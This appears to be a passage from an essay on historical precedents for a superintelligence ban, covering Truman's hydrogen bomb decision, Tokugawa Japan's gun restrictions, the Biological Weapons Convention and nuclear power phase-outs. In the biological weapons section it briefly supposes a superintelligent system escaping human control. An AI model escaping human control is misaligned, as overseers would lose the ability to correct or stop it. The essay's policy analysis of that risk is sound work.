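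They disagreed about the terms. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to commit itself unconditionally. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. They argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the United States could answer a Soviet super with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped to set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote a separate annex, wanted the president to declare it wrong to begin developing such a weapon and to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

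The majority's "never" is the nearest thing in this history to a permanent ban, though it would have bound only one country. It was also less absolute than it sounds, since the six wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported, though by then he had strong reasons to play down his opposition. The advisers still supported other nuclear weapons. In the same report they urged the commission to study building more plants for bomb material and to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons. They were willing to forgo the super partly because they thought the United States already had an adequate substitute.

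McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described what followed in a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books. The commissioners split three to two against the super, and Truman asked three officials to advise him: the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States would not stop others from building the weapon by holding back alone, and that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have one when the United States did not. The three officials took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and when they nodded, he said, "we have no choice."

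Truman announced the decision the same day. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he promised that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Castro now makes the same argument about China and AI. It is a good answer to the six advisers who wanted the United States to stop alone, but it does not address the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, which nobody presented to Truman as an option.

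On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device with a yield of 10 megatons, equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT. In the spring of 1954 it tested a 15-megaton device, with more than 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design in August 1953 and showed in November 1955 that it could also build a full superbomb.

### The test ban that nobody proposed

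Bundy thought Truman made the right choice between the options he had, but should have had another. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Scientists could not be sure a design worked until they tested it, and instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect the explosion, as they had detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949. So the ban would not have needed inspectors on Soviet territory, which Stalin would never have allowed. Both countries could have continued theoretical research, so neither would have had to start from nothing if the other cheated.

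In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, judged that the advisers had been basically right. According to Bundy, York argued that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test, it would have had plenty of time to catch up, with a far larger stock of atomic bombs to protect it meanwhile. Bundy found this technically convincing, but he thought no president could have survived politically once it was known that the Soviet Union had gone ahead while the United States held back.

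The 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere gives his proposal some support, because it too relied on detection from outside and had lasted almost twenty years when he wrote. But the governments that signed it gave up much less, since the leading ones already had hydrogen bombs and could go on testing underground. A ban that kept the weapon from existing had to begin before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, saw this and in early 1952 argued privately for delaying the test, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson would not change the plan.

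Evidence from Soviet archives has since weakened the case for a missed chance. German Goncharov, a weapons physicist who worked largely from papers in the Russian Presidential Archive, found that the Soviet program began well before Truman's decision. His *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) shows that Fuchs handed over details of the early American designs in March 1948, and that in June the Soviet government ordered its scientists to study whether they could build a hydrogen bomb. By the end of the year Andrei Sakharov had conceived the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* dates the order to build and test a weapon to 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

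These dates are strong evidence against the majority's hope that American restraint would set an example. Soviet leaders had reacted to American theoretical studies as if a weapon were on the way. If the United States had renounced the super while its theorists kept working, Soviet intelligence would probably have reported the work, and Stalin might well have concluded that the renunciation was a trick.

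The archival evidence is more favorable to a mutual ban. Holloway concluded in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 all made the Soviet effort more urgent. The 1954 test also gave Soviet physicists a technical clue. They had spent years on a design that could not work, and Fuchs's information had not led them to one that could. News of the huge explosion convinced them that an effective design existed, and Goncharov reports that they found its central principle within about two months. A ban that prevented the American tests would have denied them that clue and so would probably have delayed the full Soviet superbomb, even if Stalin had intended to cheat.

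Stalin still had good reasons to refuse a ban on the hydrogen bomb. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had produced enough plutonium for three atomic bombs and had used one in its test. The United States had 56 in 1948. A ban would have left the Soviet Union well behind in atomic bombs, the only nuclear weapons still allowed.

The two governments would also have had to agree on what they were banning. The General Advisory Committee wanted to continue work on "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to improve a fission explosion. In 1950 Soviet designers calculated that they could get several hundred kilotons from fission alone, and their first hydrogen bomb, in 1953, yielded about 400 kilotons. The governments might have disagreed about whether an explosion of that size broke the ban. Detection was also harder than it looks in hindsight, because the United States could have caught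 a violation only at the last step, when the bomb was tested. Holloway notes that the American monitoring system was ready only just in time for the first Soviet atomic test, and that Washington knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen program until the test of August 1953.

Bundy's complaint was that nobody tried to negotiate a ban. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, or that a ban would have lasted forever. Secrecy kept the question from the public, the officials who studied it stuck to their own agencies' concerns, and the scientists on each side came to see the others as enemies. The American and Soviet governments never discussed an alternative with each other, so the hydrogen bomb is not an example of a mutual ban that failed. But the lack of an attempt was not an accident. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a ban in writing three months before Truman decided, and the rivalry was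 so intense that the people around him hardly considered it.

### Countries that chose not to build

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many more could have built them. Swedish defense scientists began studying a bomb soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the country's supreme commander publicly argued for nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so the government postponed the decision while research continued. Sweden then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Swiss government declared in 1958 that its army should have nuclear weapons, and in 1962 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban them. Switzerland signed the treaty in 1969, although a small official committee kept studying the subject until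 1988.

South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs and stopped under pressure from the United States. West Germany and Japan had the industry and the scientists to build bombs but relied on American protection instead.

The prediction that someone would build nuclear weapons was therefore correct, but not every country that could build them did. If competition simply forced countries to adopt whatever made their rivals stronger, as in Dafoe's mechanism, there should be more than nine nuclear powers by now. Sweden and Switzerland have remained rich and independent without the bomb.

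The bomb is still not a forgone technology, because not every country able to build it abstained. Several of those that did could do without a bomb because the United States had one and might use it on their behalf, an advantage that a worldwide ban could not offer. Sweden was officially neutral, but its leaders had reason to think that the United States would not leave it to the Soviet Union. It is easier to give up a weapon when a friendly power keeps it, but if nobody had the weapon, these countries would have had less need of protection.

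The inevitability objection holds if even one country builds the technology, so these cases do not refute it. They do bear on how hard a ban would be to enforce. Treaties, alliances and pressure from a stronger country kept most of the capable countries from building the bomb, including some that had started work on it. Those methods worked much less well on the United States and the Soviet Union, because neither had a protector and each believed the other would go ahead.

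## Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1867, the Japanese kept their guns, but for about two centuries they hardly used them on one another and did little to improve them. Japan in this period is the best-known example of a society said to have given up a decisive weapon. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, wrote in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan's armies had tens of thousands of guns in the 1590s, but that after the country's civil wars ended, its warriors went back to their swords and kept to them until American warships arrived in 1853. Writers on arms control still repeat this account, though historians of Japan reject much of it.

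### From the first muskets to Perry's warships

In 1543 a ship carrying Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at Tanegashima, a southern island. The island's lord bought two of their matchlocks (muskets fired with a burning cord) and ordered a sword maker to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. Japan was in the middle of a long period of civil war, and within two years smiths in three towns were making matchlocks.

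Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, a review of Perrin's book, repeats Perrin's figures of 10,000 gunners in one army at a battle in 1575 and 40,000 in the forces that invaded Korea in the 1590s. The first figure is probably too high. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, a survey of firearms in the period, thinks Oda Nobunaga, who won the 1575 battle, had fewer guns than most accounts report. But gunners made up about 30 percent of Japanese forces by the time of the Korean invasions, so guns had certainly become ordinary weapons.

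Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and founded the shogunate three years later. His family crushed its last serious opponents in 1615. Apart from a large revolt in 1637 and 1638, Japan had no major civil conflict for more than two centuries, and it fought no foreign wars. The shogunate also cut most ties with other countries. It expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch traders to an islet at Nagasaki. This isolation lasted until Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in 1853. Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with the weapons they had, so they rearmed.

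### Perrin's explanation

Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind, though he conceded that Japan offered "no exact analogy". He answered people who think nobody can stop progress by calling it "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop" (quoted in *Giving Up the Bomb*, a review in the magazine RAIN). In his account, as Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarized it, the shoguns in effect abolished guns without ever officially banning them.

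In Perrin's account, which the blogger lupusyonderboy summarizes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, they did this mainly by controlling supply. In 1607 the government ordered gunsmiths to move to Nagahama and to clear every order with the capital, Edo (now Tokyo). A commissioner of guns approved almost no orders except the shogun's own. The shogun paid the smiths even when they made nothing, which gave them less reason to sell in secret, and many of them turned to making swords. By 1673 the government alternated between ordering 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. At that rate, the smiths would have needed about fifty years to equip the 10,000 gunners of 1575.

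Perrin also thought that the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, were glad to see guns go. They had spent their careers mastering the sword, spear and bow, and a quickly trained peasant with a matchlock could kill the best of them. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists two further reasons from his book: foreigners had come to think Japan too strong to invade, and the Japanese despised a Western culture they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce. The essay questions whether ethics or taste could have settled a matter of national defense, which is a fair criticism. A ruling class may hate a weapon and still buy it if the alternative is defeat. The point about invasion matters more, because a country that expects no attack can more safely give up weapons it dislikes.

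Retellings have exaggerated how far Japan gave up guns. For example, the geographer Jared Diamond says in *How to Get Rich* that the authorities cut production to three guns a year, and that Japan had no guns left when Commodore Perry arrived.

### The guns that remained

Japanese historians have argued against Perrin since the 1980s, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) sets out their case in English. Their best evidence comes from local surveys. Farmers in the main parts of Kumamoto, a southern domain (a regional lord's territory), had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, farmers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had only 200. The 955 households of one group of mountain villages owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Galindo García cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation nationwide throughout the period.

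Farmers used these guns to hunt and to scare boars and deer away from their crops. They needed licenses, and villages helped decide who could have one. Enomoto describes a village that thought a man too selfish to keep his gun for another year and gave it to somebody more trustworthy. But in 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and farmers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Farmers who rose up against their lord might bring guns, but they fired them as signals. Even after the revolt of 1637, in which both sides did shoot to kill, a new lord gave the surviving rebels back the guns his predecessor had confiscated.

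The warriors kept guns too. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, found that gunsmiths kept supplying the shogun's arsenals, and that the warrior elite carried guns in hunting parades, weddings and funerals. Samurai also made marksmanship into a martial art, and eight schools of shooting produced 72 scrolls on it between 1608 and 1621. This evidence fits poorly with Perrin's account, in which samurai wanted to be rid of the gun. They seem to have objected less to guns than to commoners using them as weapons.

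### Peace and control

Gun production did fall. Smiths in Sakai, one of the main gunmaking towns, made 3,883 guns in 1653 and no more than about 500 a year by 1700. But production peaked almost half a century after the order of 1607, while hunters and farmers were buying guns under license, so it declined later and less steadily than Perrin's account implies.

Historians disagree about why guns declined. lupusyonderboy quotes Conrad Totman, who wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge, who thought peace had made them irrelevant. Alexander Astroth sides with Perrin on this point, arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacturing to keep weapons from the regional lords. Later events favor Totman and Lorge in one respect, since the lords did not begin an arms race after the shogunate let gunsmiths in the two main centers take private orders again in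 1731 and 1746.

The two explanations are compatible, since the shoguns' controls helped keep the peace that made guns less useful. Lords had to spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched travelers for guns going into the city and for hostages leaving it. A lord who wanted to arm for war therefore faced great expense and the risk of losing his family, and he had little reason to fear that his neighbors were arming. In this way, the shogunate reversed the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes.

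Some lords still made guns in secret. The lord of Sendai, a rich northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking from the shogunate's suppliers and then set up his own works, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*. The works survived into the nineteenth century. The shogunate could not stop all secret production even though it held lords' families hostage, but it did not need to, because a few more matchlocks in Sendai could not overthrow the shogun. A ban on superintelligence might have much less room for error, since a single violation could defeat it.

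### Were guns a forgone technology?

The gun itself fails the test, because the Japanese went on making and using guns, and armies elsewhere went on fighting with them.

Japan's treatment of better guns is a closer parallel to a ban on superintelligence. The flintlock, which strikes its own spark and so needs no burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. Japan had skilled gunsmiths and examples to copy, so it could probably have made flintlocks, but for two centuries they were only gifts and objects of study there. European armies did adopt the flintlock, so this too was restraint by one country, and it resembles a national ban more than a worldwide one.

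The temptation to develop better guns was also fairly weak, because in peacetime only a lord planning a rebellion or a shogun expecting an invasion had much to gain from them. Guns may not have been so decisive, either. Morillo (1995) compared Japan with Europe in *Guns and Government* and found that Japanese lords had built large, disciplined infantry armies before they had muskets. He thought bows could do much of what muskets did, and that the musket's chief advantage was probably that soldiers learned to use it more easily. If he is right, we can learn little from Japan about whether people could give up something that would make its owner far stronger or richer.

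The Japanese case is more informative about the political conditions for restraint. Morillo argues that before unification Japan was in practice a set of independent states competing for survival. Those states bought guns as fast as they could, as theories of competition predict. They stopped competing once a single authority ruled them, and a lasting worldwide ban might also need one. But the lords of Japan did not create that authority by negotiation. The Tokugawa imposed it after their armies, which used guns, won a war. Campaigners who want governments to agree on a ban can cite the peace that followed as a precedent, but not the way Japan reached it.

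Restraint also depended on isolation. Diamond argues that it could work only in a country without threatening neighbors. When a European prince banned firearms, he says, either a neighboring prince invaded or the first prince realized his mistake and bought guns again. Diamond names no such prince, and he is careless about other details, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. In 1979, Watt similarly had serious doubts that an oddity from a closed, feudal country in a long peace could show that people can control technology.

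### The end of the restraint

The Japanese were worried about foreign powers before Perry arrived. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons. In 1842 Sakuma Shōzan reported unfavorably on Edo's coastal defenses. By then the shogunate was short of money and its gun industry had declined. It had tried for more than two centuries to keep the lords from making their own weapons, but it could not rearm the country by itself, so it now urged them to make weapons. Some lords then became too strong for it to control, and the shogunate fell in 1867.

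This ending supports the inevitability objection. Japan's internal arrangements had held up well against cheating, but they did not affect weapons development in Europe and America. Once foreigners with better weapons could reach Japan in force, its rulers had to rearm or accept the foreigners' terms. If only one country banned superintelligence, it would be exposed in the same way.

A worldwide ban would differ from Japan's restrictions because it would cover every country. Western states improved their guns openly for two centuries, with large armies to buy them and frequent wars to test them. A defector under a worldwide ban would have to work in secret and without customers. This advantage would be smaller if the ban began after most of the research was done.

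The restraint also lasted 215 years, from the end of the revolt in 1638 to Perry's arrival in 1853. A samurai who predicted in 1638 that Japan would one day have to catch up with foreign weapons would have been right, but even his grandchildren would not have lived to see it. In Borretti's terms, rearmament was not 200-inevitable. A ban on superintelligence that began in 2026 and lasted as long would end in 2241, and under the objection it would still count as only a delay.

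The shogunate had an easier task during those 215 years than governments enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have. Guns in Japan barely improved and nobody inside the country was fighting a war, so the temptation to rearm stayed low until foreign ships appeared. If chips and permitted AI kept improving under a ban, the temptation to break it would probably grow every decade.

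## Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permanently bans a whole class of weapons, and nearly every country has joined it. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention, signed it, and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons program in history, which supports the inevitability objection. But most countries able to make biological weapons seem not to have done so, and armies have rarely used them. How far this history applies to superintelligence depends partly on how much governments thought they were giving up by renouncing biological weapons.

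### The American renunciation

The United States had run a biological warfare program since the Second World War. Soon after taking office in 1969, President Richard Nixon ordered a review of it and of the older chemical program, the first such review in more than 15 years. For a meeting on 30 October, National Security Council staff summarized four options for biological weapons, ranging from keeping a full arsenal to doing only defensive research. The Defense Secretary's office recommended defensive research only. According to the typed summary, all other agencies agreed, but someone added "except JCS" (the Joint Chiefs of Staff) by hand.

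On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced every method of biological warfare, limited research to defense and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). His reason was that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which might include global epidemics. He also supported the principles of a British draft treaty and hoped the American example would contribute to peace.

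Truman was unwilling to give up the hydrogen bomb when the Soviet Union might build one, but Nixon was not worried about giving up biological weapons. He said that doing so would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints". The United States gave them up before any treaty required it to, and without knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

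### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. The convention has no end date, but a member can withdraw with three months' notice. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) counts 189 countries as bound by it.

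No inspectors enforce these promises. A member that suspects another of breaking them can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto any action against themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, to press a debunked conspiracy theory about weapons in Ukraine. Members have also agreed to report on their activities each year, but no international body checks whether the reports are true.

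Inspection would be difficult in any case, because the convention bans work according to its purpose, and a vaccine laboratory may need much of the same equipment and staff as a weapons laboratory. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have let outsiders visit facilities, arguing that visits would miss cheating and expose defense and business secrets. Governments are still negotiating. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group that met in August had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations, including those on verification, for a conference in 2027. In December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*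 (2026).

American officials knew from the start that they might miss a violation. The 1969 summary said that intelligence on biological weapons was "necessarily very limited" and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". They were willing to support a ban they could not verify because they did not think they would need biological weapons of their own if somebody broke it.

### The Soviet program

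The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before it signed the convention. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded the work, much of it through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian enterprise. By the 1980s the program employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote in a memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their program better. Inspections might have shown them they were wrong, though Soviet leaders could still have wanted the weapons for other reasons.

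In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The next year the American government said publicly that it suspected an accident at a military facility, but it could not prove this. Outside experts disagreed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and found that most victims had been downwind of the military facility on a single day.

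The United States first formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in January 1984, according to the US State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025). Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the program had existed, and a month later he said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That outbreak, the first strong public clue to the program, was an accident that happened seven years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. The official admission came 20 years after the signing, and only after a change of regime.

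### Compliance since 1992

In its 2025 report, the State Department concluded that North Korea has an offensive program and that Russia still has one, which it says absorbed the Soviet program. It raised concerns about China and Iran without finding that either has a program now. Russia has said in its annual reports to the other members that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. The State Department also described expensive renovations at a Russian military institute that once worked on weapons.

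These are one government's findings about its rivals, and they rest partly on secret evidence. In 2005 the State Department named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Two of them, Cuba and Syria, are not among the four countries in the 2025 assessments. Iraq had a biological weapons program until 1991, and before the 2003 invasion American officials said it had such weapons, but searchers afterwards found none. Outsiders can also err in the other direction, as they did when they underestimated the Soviet program for years.

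Even if the State Department is right about Russia and North Korea, and its concerns about China and Iran are justified, that makes four countries out of 189. Many of the others never had the means or the wish to build biological weapons, so their membership shows little. But according to the 1969 summary, virtually any industrial nation could produce them, and there are now dozens of such nations. Most of these seem to have abstained, though the convention has no inspectors, so a few could have undetected programs.

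### How much states gave up

Abstaining from biological weapons is weak evidence of restraint if the weapons were of little use, as American officials believed. The National Security Council staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable, hard to control and too slow to stop an attack. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, they would probably add nothing to what nuclear weapons had done. The staff knew of no nation that considered them important to its security. Britain had already dropped its offensive program in the 1950s, after it had its own atomic bomb, though no treaty required it to.

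The same review treated chemical weapons differently. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were useless, but they thought they might need chemical ones. Officials could imagine armies using them on a European battlefield, and the Defense Secretary's office wanted to keep enough to retaliate in kind. The United States had about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents. Nixon kept these when he gave up biological weapons, but he promised not to use them first. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decision, renamed the two programs the "Chemical Warfare Program" and the "Biological Research Program".

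The history of warfare fits this explanation. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an interagency report from the same review, wrongly found no known use of biological weapons in modern times, though Japan had used them against Chinese civilians during the Second World War. Still, their use was already rare before the convention existed, so the convention is only part of the reason it has been rare since. The report also listed four conflicts in which armies had used lethal chemical weapons, three of them after the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war. Since the protocol covered both, it can't explain by itself why armies used chemical weapons more readily than biological ones.

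The Soviet program is the main evidence that states gave up something valuable. Soviet leaders had thousands of nuclear weapons and still spent heavily on biological ones, risking a scandal. They may have misjudged what the weapons could do, or feared an American program that had ended. But the inevitability objection requires only that somebody expects to benefit, and they evidently did.

Countries without nuclear weapons may also have given up more than the United States did, because biological weapons were cheap and a weak country might have hoped to deter a strong one with them. The nuclear powers had an interest in a ban because a cheap weapon of mass destruction would have reduced their advantage. The leading AI developers have no such incentive to ban superintelligence, since they would lose their lead.

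Building biological weapons does not meet the definition of a forgone technology, because several countries have done it. Using them in war comes much closer to meeting it. Iraq had biological weapons during the Gulf War of 1991 and did not use them, and nobody has found that the Soviet Union ever used its arsenal in battle. Giordano's *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* describes a report by European governments that someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a frog toxin, but murdering one person is very different from biological warfare. If superintelligence were built, restraint in using it might come too late.

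### Bans that one violation would defeat

The Soviet violation was enormous, but the convention survived it. The United States did not restart its offensive program when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, or when it learned the extent of the cheating. Dafoe's theory of competition predicts that rivals will copy a weapon if it makes its owner stronger. American leaders saw no need to copy this one, because their nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union also got little political benefit from its program, since a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Other countries continued to abstain, and each one that did left fewer places where an accident, a theft or a war could start an epidemic.

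A ban on biological weapons loses some of its benefit with each country that breaks it, but keeps most of it if only one does. A single violation might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence. If one country built a system that escaped human control, or that let that country dominate everyone else, the other countries would not be protected by their own compliance.

This difference changes how much compliance a ban needs to succeed. Suppose 20 countries could break a ban in secret, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so. On average, 19 will comply, which would be a good result for a ban on biological weapons. But the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If one violation is enough to defeat the ban, it will probably fail. Reducing the chance of failure to 10 percent would require each country's chance of cheating to fall to about 0.5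 percent.

These figures are only illustrative, and the chance of failure also grows with every year a ban has to last. But they show why the number of actors able to build superintelligence matters. If two countries could build it instead of 20, each with the same 5 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats would be just under 10 percent. A ban that one violation would defeat is therefore much more plausible while only the United States and China are serious contenders than if dozens of countries could build superintelligence.

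A country that starts a secret superintelligence project has broken the ban, but the project does this kind of harm only if it succeeds, and others can still stop it if they find it in time. The record on biological weapons is discouraging here. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its program for well over a decade, and a superintelligence project might need much less time than that.

But the convention's members never set up inspections, so its history provides little evidence about how well inspectors would do. Frontier AI might also be easier to find than a weapons laboratory disguised as a vaccine plant, at least while it requires enormous data centers and power supplies. Governments that wanted to ban superintelligence would have to build a system for finding prohibited projects before the ban began. The countries that signed the 1972 convention could put off that work for half a century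 because they could tolerate being wrong about who was cheating.

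## Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better example than biological weapons of a valuable technology that countries turned down. Reactors produce electricity day and night with very little air pollution. Yet Austria never switched on the one it built, Italy and Germany closed theirs, and American utilities stopped ordering new ones in 1978. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear energy among the technologies of substantial economic value that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns.

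In many places, the main obstacle to nuclear power was cost, and a company that drops a project because it would lose money is not showing restraint. A useful test of restraint is whether somebody would have built or run the reactor if the law and the safety rules had allowed it.

### Votes against reactors

Poor economics cannot explain why Austria never started its finished 692-megawatt reactor at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. The owners had already spent about 1.4 billion euros in today's money on the plant and wanted to run it. In November 1978 the government asked voters whether to start it, and they refused by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and attempts to lift the ban faded after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine.

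Italians voted in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, to repeal laws that helped the state to build reactors, and Italy closed its last two in 1990. A later government planned to build new ones, but in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, about 94 percent of voters in another referendum rejected the plan. Italy gave up less than Germany did, because its reactors had never supplied more than about 5 percent of its electricity.

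In 2010 Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. After Fukushima the government closed eight of them and set the end of 2022 as the deadline for the rest. Before that deadline, Russia cut its gas deliveries and electricity prices soared. The last three reactors had a combined capacity of about 4 gigawatts and supplied about 6 percent of the country's electricity in 2022. Even so, the government let them run for only three and a half months past the deadline and closed them on 15 April 2023.

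*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites an estimate that Germany's nuclear plant closures after Fukushima cost German society three to eight billion euros a year, because power companies burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. That is a large sum, but no more than about 0.3 percent of Germany's annual economic output.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

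The United States never banned nuclear power, although some states restricted it. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978 and cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that about 40 percent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979, though many people blame the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March of that year for the decline.

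Koomey and Hultman give more weight to demand and interest rates. Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3 percent a year after the oil shocks. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 percent more. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent, which was ruinous for plants that took years to build and earned nothing until they were finished.

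The timing of the cancellations shows that the 1979 accident was not the main cause, but safety rules could still have contributed, because they had multiplied before then. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. The institute cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

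An increase of 176 percent means costs nearly tripled. But plants begun in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much as those begun ten years earlier, which leaves a further threefold increase to explain. Rules introduced after the mid-1970s explain part of this, and bad management explains another part. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72 percent of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. It also cites a survey in which construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of problems such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas.

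Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to measure how safety rules affected the cost of the airtight containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. The Institute for Progress applies this figure to whole plants, but the costs in the study made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total. The figure also leaves out redesigns that were partly meant to improve safety, so the full effect of safety on the building's cost was probably larger.

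Public opposition may also have raised the cost of nuclear power. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, while coal plants did not. If local opponents made reactors more expensive by fighting them, their efforts to restrain the technology partly explain its poor economics.

Nobody has separated these causes precisely. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank skeptical of regulation, finds it hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of management and design. It adds that some rules responded to real dangers, such as a 1975 fire at a nuclear plant in Alabama. The best reading of the evidence is that safety rules explain a substantial part of the rise in costs, but that weak demand would have stopped most orders anyway, since few utilities in 1980 would have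 wanted even a cheap reactor.

Later events also suggest that cost mattered more than prohibition. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 with 15 years left on its license. Natural gas was historically cheap at the time and demand was growing slowly, according to Physics Today. Shapero's *Evaluating Economic Factors in the Consideration of Applications* reports that Kentucky lifted its moratorium on new nuclear plants in 2017. Eight years later, the state still had none. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that Vogtle 3 and 4, the two reactors that a utility did finish in Georgia, were seven years late and more than $16 billion over the estimate.

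### Accidents, lobbyists and demand

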